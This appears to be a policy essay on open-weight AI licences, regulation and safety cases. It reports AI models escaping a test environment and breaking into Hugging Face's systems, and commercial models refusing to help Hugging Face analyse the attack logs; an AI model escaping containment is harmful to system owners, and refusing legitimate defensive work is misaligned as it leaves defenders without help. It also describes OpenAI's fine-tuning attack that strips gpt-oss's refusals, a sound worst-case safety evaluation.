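A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The definition of "open-source" could matter a great deal here, since use restrictions make Meta's Muse Spark Open fail the Open Source Definition, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has one of the most permissive licences available.

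Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes safety tests for every model, whatever its country of origin, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Developers would have to pass these tests to sell or offer a model in the United States. This seems better targeted than a ban by nationality, since American weights with the same abilities would help an attacker just as much. But the tests would have to include fine-tuned versions. Otherwise, a model could pass because it refuses harmful requests, and someone else could then fine-tune it to stop refusing.

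### Practical and free-speech objections

One practical objection to a ban is that it may come too late. Reports of the administration's renewed push appeared on 20 July. Feng (2026) notes in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that a week later developers around the world, including Americans, could download K3's weights. A ban passed after that date could still stop American cloud companies from offering the model.

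Khawam argues that export controls can work on open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. For a model as large as K3, one obvious point is the host, but a small model that runs on a laptop has no host to control.

Strict rules for American companies could also send users to Chinese open weights. A group of senators made this argument in August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to disable two hosted models. They called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) connects a possible ban with digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

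The free-speech objection comes from the First Amendment, which limits the American government's power to require permission before someone publishes. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about exporting encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads weights to exchange ideas, and the facts that weaken a developer's copyright claim to weights also weaken its claim that they are speech.

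Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and argues that any licensing scheme should have First Amendment protections built in regardless. When the government licenses speech, courts generally expect clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. These protections would make it harder for officials to punish a developer they dislike, and they would benefit publishers of restricted and libre models equally. They would also make it harder to hold back a model because of vague suspicions, which could be a problem if evaluators needed months to find out what the model could do.

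### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list (商务部, 2026). The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it.

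New open-source AI releases would instead qualify for automatic licences, with approval more or less on filing, according to a ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (roughly, "Commerce ministry explains revisions to the export control catalogue"). Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website or app would not.

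According to 荣, the draft restricts the core technology of a large model if it meets any one of three conditions: training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten best. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. V4-Pro falls below it but meets the ranking condition.

荣 expects the open versions of V4-Pro, K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to escape the restrictions because they are already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so that exception does not cover it. The draft therefore treats V4-Pro's MIT licence and K3's commercial restrictions alike. Under European law, Moonshot would lose the exemption because of K3's licence if it had not already lost it because of systemic risk. In China, "open source" seems to mean little more than that people can download the weights.

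The draft would still ban exports of AI methods for generating and mutating malicious code, and would restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Automatic licences presumably cover only restricted technologies, since banned ones cannot be licensed. It is less clear how officials would treat a general model that has also learned to write malicious code.

### Which behaviour the definitions reward

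Europe's exemption could encourage a developer to drop its use restrictions, because an unmodified Apache licence avoids any argument about whether the restrictions are proportionate. Google's licence change for Gemma 4 had that effect, although Google said it made the change for its developers' convenience.

The incentive is weak for the most capable models. Models above the systemic-risk threshold get no exemption, so their developers can ban weapons work or charge hosts without losing anything under this part of the Act. Below the threshold, the exemption spares developers some documentation and the need to appoint a representative. That might persuade a small foreign developer with no lawyers in Europe to avoid such terms, but probably not a company that hopes to earn millions from hosts.

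The Commission has also allowed for the bans that matter most for safety. A developer can qualify for the exemption and still restrict use by replacing a long list like Meta's with a few narrow bans, such as one on biological weapons. This would lose little protection, since most applications already omit the license terms of the models they use.

The duties the exemption lifts may matter more than the bans it discourages. Regulators lose their right to request technical documentation, including test results, for qualifying models below the threshold. These are often small models that people can run at home and fine-tune cheaply. Regulators can run their own tests on the published weights, but they can't learn from the weights what the developer found or which tests it skipped. A developer could volunteer that information, and the EU could require a short safety report from exempt developers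 without changing their licences.

The gratis test can discourage developers from making safety agreements with hosts. If a model is below the systemic-risk threshold, its developer would lose the exemption by signing a paid agreement with large hosts, even if the agreement also required them to filter dangerous requests. The developer might keep the exemption under paragraph 84 if the agreement were free and included the same safety duty, but it would have less reason to negotiate an agreement that earned it no money.

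China's draft and the rescinded American rule both favour publication itself. Under the Chinese draft, a company may need an individual licence to install a restricted model for one foreign hospital, but can expect automatic approval to publish the weights for everyone. The hospital would be named in a contract, which could require it to keep the weights private. Publishing the weights gives the same model to people no government has checked, under any licence the developer chooses.

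## Which parts of the safety case depend on the licence

A law can make a developer's paperwork depend on its licence, but the developer still needs a safety case for the release. It can build that case from six claims. The table compares how well each claim holds up if the same weights are released under the MIT licence, a list of banned purposes like Llama 4's, or commercial terms like Kimi K3's.

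| Claim | MIT | Behavioural restrictions | Commercial restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot cause severe harm | Depends on the weights | The same, but a ban may discourage outsiders from checking | The same |
| Its safeguards last | Anyone may remove them | Removing them may break the licence but is no harder | Anyone may remove them |
| Misuse is deterred | Only by the law and the user's conscience | Also by the licence, for people who obey licences | Barely, since the terms concern payment |
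| The marginal risk is small | Depends on what attackers can already get | The same for attackers, smaller for companies that obey the ban | The same for attackers |
| Openness helps defenders | All defenders may use the model | Some defenders may not | Defenders may pay more for hosted access |
| Problems can be dealt with afterwards | The developer can warn people and publish a better model | It can also object to copies that break the terms | It can also go to the hosts it has contracts with |

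A developer does not need all six claims. If a model could not help anyone do severe harm even without its refusals, it would matter much less how long the refusals last. If it could help, and users can easily remove the refusals, the developer has to rely on the other claims. Deterrence is the only one of those that could depend mainly on a ban in the licence.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, it tried to make the larger of the model's two versions as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Developers usually report how often an open model refuses unsafe requests, which describes the version they released, but a determined attacker will use a fine-tuned version instead.

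OpenAI considered an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. The attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on the finished one. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainers want.

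The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

For biology, they taught gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned and trained it on expert questions. Early tests had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. So they had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they used 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

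OpenAI compared the results with its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below this level, so it used o3 as a baseline.

| Test | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
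| Biology tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Slightly better than before the training, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field.

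The procedure assumes that bad actors ignore the licence, which is the right assumption for a worst case. The attacker fine-tunes the model for weapons work because the equipment allows it, and would do the same if gpt-oss carried Meta's list of banned uses. OpenAI's results would therefore have been equally good evidence under almost any licence.

The modified gpt-oss beat human experts on written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, but not at correcting laboratory protocols. OpenAI found this acceptable largely because o3 did about as well and OpenAI had judged o3 safe enough. If that judgement was wrong, the conclusion about gpt-oss was probably wrong too.

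Wallace and colleagues also admit that a real attacker might get more out of the model. They used fairly simple tools and small datasets, which included no real vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. They did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data, though later experiments suggest a serious attacker would try to.

The hacking result is now a poor guide to other models. The researchers attributed most of gpt-oss's failures to general weaknesses that developers were working hard to fix, such as managing time poorly and giving up too early on promising approaches. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that in July 2026 other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. A developer releasing a model today would have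 to run the tests again.

The licence affects who else can run a developer's safety tests. Apache 2.0 lets an independent laboratory remove gpt-oss's refusals, repeat the tests and publish the modified model. Under Llama 4's terms, the laboratory would first have to work out whether the ban on removing safety measures covers research. If a licence is restrictive, outsiders may therefore have to rely more on the developer's word for its claims about severe harm.

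### Comparing a release with what attackers already have

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It found that on most of its tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues say they gave this comparison more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases because a developer can do little once the weights are public.

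"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compares a modified gpt-oss with ordinary versions of its open rivals, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The rivals were not fine-tuned for biology or given the same tools, so an attacker could probably have got more out of them than their scores suggest. The estimate is therefore cautious, because it overstates how much gpt-oss added. Still, the paper describes its results as noisy and states only a belief that the marginal risk is small.

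Marginal risk has a serious weakness as an industry-wide standard because small increases compound. Suppose each of ten releases makes attackers 5% more capable than the best earlier model did. Every developer could truthfully say its own model added little, yet after the tenth release attackers would be about 63% more capable than at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability.

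Comparing an open model with a closed one is also less reassuring than it looks, because the two might add the same risk on the day of release and very different risks two years later. An attacker in 2025 might have got similar help by tricking o3, but OpenAI could later withdraw o3, which it could not do with gpt-oss.

The licence makes no difference to attackers, who can already use every model they can download. A new MIT model therefore adds little for them if an equally capable one is available under strict terms. A company that obeys licences has fewer models to choose from. If all the best models banned military work and an equally good one then appeared under MIT, it would help a law-abiding arms manufacturer a great deal but would not help a terrorist group. A developer who thinks the arms manufacturer is dangerous should count the manufacturer's gain as marginal risk, but tests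 like OpenAI's do not measure it.

A capable MIT model can also weaken other developers' bans, much as Gemma 4 weakened the terms of the older Gemma models.

### A model of who gets deterred

A small calculation helps to show how much a behavioural restriction could contribute. Divide the people who might do harm with a model into groups, and let *n* be the number in each group, *d* the share whom the licence deters, and *h* the harm that each undeterred member does. The total is

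total harm = sum over groups of *n* × (1 − *d*) × *h*.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 careless firms that would each do 1 unit of harm, perhaps by screening job applicants with a biased system. A ban deters 60% of them because their lawyers read it. There are also 10 determined attackers, and the ban deters none of them.

| | Each attacker does 1,000 units | Each attacker does 10 units |
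|---|---|---|
| Harm from firms without the ban | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm from attackers | 10,000 | 100 |
| Total without the ban | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| Total with the ban | 10,400 | 500 |
| Reduction | About 5% | About 55% |

The ban prevents 600 units of harm in both cases, but the amount left depends on how much harm each attacker can do. If each can do 1,000 units, a developer who cites the licence is addressing a twentieth of the total harm. If each can do only 10, the licence prevents more than half of it.

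The two cases correspond roughly to different kinds of model. A small model that writes convincing rejection letters may be in the right-hand column, since a determined criminal can't do much more damage with it than a careless business can. A model that could help someone make a pandemic virus belongs far to the left of the table, because each attacker might do millions of units of harm. With these numbers, the ban removes half the harm if each attacker does 20 units, but only 1% if each does 5,900.

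If a developer does not know which case applies and considers both equally likely, the expected harm without the ban is 6,050 units. The ban still prevents 600, a reduction of about 10%. Averaging the two percentages would give the wrong answer because the case with the dangerous attackers contains most of the harm.

The 60% figure is also high. Audits suggest that developers often drop bans when they pass models on. If only one firm in ten learned of the ban, it would deter 6% of all firms and prevent 60 units of harm instead of 600. If every firm learned of it but half of those deterred switched to an MIT-licensed model and did the same harm, the ban would prevent 300 units.

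Deterrence also usually requires some chance of getting caught. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* notes that developers often have no practical way to detect misuse, and if so, that chance is small. A large firm still has some reason to worry because its employees might reveal the misuse, but an attacker working alone has very little.

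Commercial restrictions barely change the balance of harms and benefits. Under Kimi K3's terms, a careless firm can use the model in its own products without asking anyone, and a large hosting company can buy permission. The terms might reduce harm indirectly if they made the model less widely available, but that would also reduce its benefits.

A behavioural restriction that prevents 600 units of harm is still worthwhile even if another 10,400 remain, provided its drawbacks do not outweigh that benefit. But a developer should present it as a way to reduce harm from careless and law-abiding users, and should not use it to make up for weak evidence about severe harm.

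### What a developer can do after a release

Suppose a developer learns, a month after releasing a model, that the version without refusals gives novices real help in growing a dangerous virus. No licence lets the developer delete the copies. Its remaining options are mostly requests, and the licence affects who has to comply with them.

Under the MIT licence, the developer can warn the authorities, publish a safer version and ask hosts and repositories to stop offering the old one. Hosts and repositories may well agree, since few companies want a reputation for distributing such a model, but the licence allows them to continue. A licence term that bans removing safety measures gives the developer a stronger complaint against whoever published a modified version, but not against a host that runs the original and complies with the licence.

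A commercial licence can help more here than a behavioural one, because the developer knows its largest hosts and has contracts with them. Those contracts could require hosts to withdraw a model within a day of a safety warning. That would strengthen the safety case for a model that most people can use only through a host.

An agreement with hosts would help less with Muse Spark Open. Meta says that the model can run on two of Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktops, whose combined memory of about a terabyte holds all the weights. These machines are expensive, but a small company can buy them and run the model without anyone outside knowing. As desktop hardware improves, no agreement with hosts will reach a growing share of a large model's users.

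### Why Meta opened one model and closed another

On 12 October, Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models, and Meta offers them only through its own services. But on 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which the PyTorch team writes about under its older name, Muse Spark 1.2.

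Meta defended the release of Muse Spark Open by citing test results and extra safety training, not the licence. An earlier version of the framework behind those tests, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, defines thresholds by catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta's argument therefore consists of the claims about severe harm and safeguards, which both concern the weights.

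Meta has said less about why Muse Wonder stays closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, cited security and performance and said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology.

Meta withheld the weights of Muse Wonder. If it thought licence terms could deal with the security concern, it could have published them under the same licence as Muse Spark Open, or a stricter one. This is some evidence that Meta does not trust its own bans to stop the people it is most worried about, but there is also a commercial explanation. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, and competitors would sell it too if they had the weights.

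Muse Glimmer, the least capable of the three Meta models, has a libre licence, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) welcomed it as open source. The middle model's licence has restrictions, and the strongest model is closed. A company that cared only about safety might release its models this way, but so might one that gave away whatever it could not sell for much. The revenue threshold in the middle model's licence suggests that money was at least part of the reason.

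Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a broader argument for openness in *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Fortune (2026) reports that the August essay presented American open models as essential to competing with DeepSeek and Moonshot, and that Meta announced its plan to open Muse Spark 1.2 at the same time.

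The balance-of-power argument is awkward for Meta because, if safety comes from spreading powerful AI widely, the strongest model most needs to be open. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had written that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). That position is sensible, but it means accepting that for some models the risk outweighs the benefit of spreading power.

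A licence could affect the balance of power, even though it does not affect OpenAI's tests. Large hosts of Muse Spark Open need Meta's agreement, so Meta could keep out a powerful rival while small developers remain free to build on the model. Whether this spreads or concentrates power depends on which deals Meta is willing to make.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The largest public argument about open weights in 2026 followed the announcement of Kimi K3 in July. American officials had begun to talk about restricting Chinese models. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) describes how a group of technology companies responded a week later with an open letter. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it.

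The signed statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that a ban is the wrong response, for two main reasons. The first is that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. The second is that closed models can also fail, perhaps in ways that outsiders cannot see, so if the world depends on a few of them, one failure could cause widespread harm.

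The letter also argues on economic grounds that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training their own, and that they keep customers from depending on one supplier.

Three days later Anthropic, which had not signed, published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company had ever wanted a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he argued that open-weight models can carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks than closed ones, because open weights are very hard to monitor or add guardrails to, and impossible to withdraw. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

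Amodei also disputed the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. For example, he said a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. He pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

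Both sides may be right about their own examples. A company that discovers a flaw in its software can often repair it within days and send the repair to every customer, so a model that finds flaws quickly is very useful to a defender, but nobody can update a human population that way. The letter's signatories use cybersecurity to support a general claim about openness, but it does not follow that openness would help against a new virus. Likewise, Amodei's argument about viruses gives little reason to worry about a model that is good at hacking but knows no biology. Neither document has measurements that would settle either question.

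Commercial interests deserve some weight here. Axios observes that Nvidia gains from any additional model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic makes money by selling access to models that only it controls. These interests do not make either argument wrong, and OpenAI signed the letter even though it sells mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent government restrictions, which would explain why it contains so little about the risks.

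Neither document mentions licence terms. Both sides attribute the danger to the weights being public, and neither suggests that a licence ban on weapons work would reduce it. Amodei argued that forbidding American businesses to use open models would do nothing to prevent attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A behavioural restriction in a licence has the same limitation, because it mostly stops people who were not planning an attack.

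When they discuss benefits, however, both sides assume that the licence grants certain permissions. The letter says that customers can adapt open models to their own needs and deploy them wherever their business requires. That is true of DeepSeek's V4-Pro but less true of Muse Spark Open, from Meta, which signed the letter. Its licence would probably prevent an electricity company from using the model to run a grid. Amodei wrote that open models cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them, but the largest hosts of Kimi K3 also owe Moonshot a share of their revenue.

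Both sides of the dispute therefore group restricted and libre models together, although the two differ mainly in their benefits. A policymaker who accepts the letter's economic case has a reason to prefer libre models, but Amodei's account of the risks gives no reason to consider a restricted model safer than a libre one with the same abilities.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya took a position between the two in its comments on Anthropic's reply. It found the cybersecurity concerns credible, but warned that limits on access could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. It recommended that regulators consider a model's capabilities and the controls they can enforce, as well as whether the model is open.

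### What restrictions cost defenders

The July break-in at Hugging Face is also an example for the other side of the argument. After OpenAI's models attacked its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models. Axios reports that these models refused because of security concerns. Hugging Face then used open models that it could run itself.

This likely happened because attack logs are full of malicious commands, and a request to explain them gives a model little evidence of whether the person asking is the victim. When Nvidia launched an alliance in support of open models the same month, it drew the general lesson that defenders who cannot run and adapt advanced AI on their own machines will be slowest to respond when speed matters most.

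The example supports the claim that open weights help defenders, but it is only one case, and the problem was the refusals. A closed developer could give known security teams a version that refuses less, and if Hugging Face had been able to get one quickly, it might not have needed an open model. But it would still have had to send the logs of the break-in to another company, which it avoided by running its own model. Such logs may contain passwords and customers' data.

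Whether a licence would have hindered the defender depends on its terms. MIT and Apache 2.0 would have allowed the work, even if the defender had to fine-tune away the model's refusals first. Kimi K3's commercial terms exempt internal use, so they would probably not affect a company investigating an attack on itself. They would probably not affect a security firm that analyses attacks for customers either, as long as it sells the analysis and not access to the model.

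Behavioural restrictions are more of a problem. Suppose attackers break into a water company's control room, and the best model the company can run is Muse Spark Open. The licence's ban on critical infrastructure uses is presumably meant to keep the model away from pumps and valves. The attackers could ignore the ban, but a cautious lawyer could read it as forbidding the company to use the model to investigate the break-in.

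The calculation about deterrence should include these losses. Suppose the example also has 200 defenders, each of whom would use the model to prevent 10 units of harm. If a broadly worded ban deters 60 of them, they no longer prevent 600 units of harm, which cancels the 600 units the ban prevented by deterring careless firms. If the ban deters only five defenders, it still prevents 550 units on balance.

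Similarly, a researcher who wants to repeat OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss with another company's model may need that company's permission, and the company may be reluctant to help someone show that its safeguards are weak.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by writing exceptions into the licence. It could let people investigate attacks on their own systems, test systems with the owner's consent, and remove refusals for research as long as they keep the modified weights private. An attacker could falsely claim any of these exceptions, but this hardly matters because the ban was not stopping attackers.
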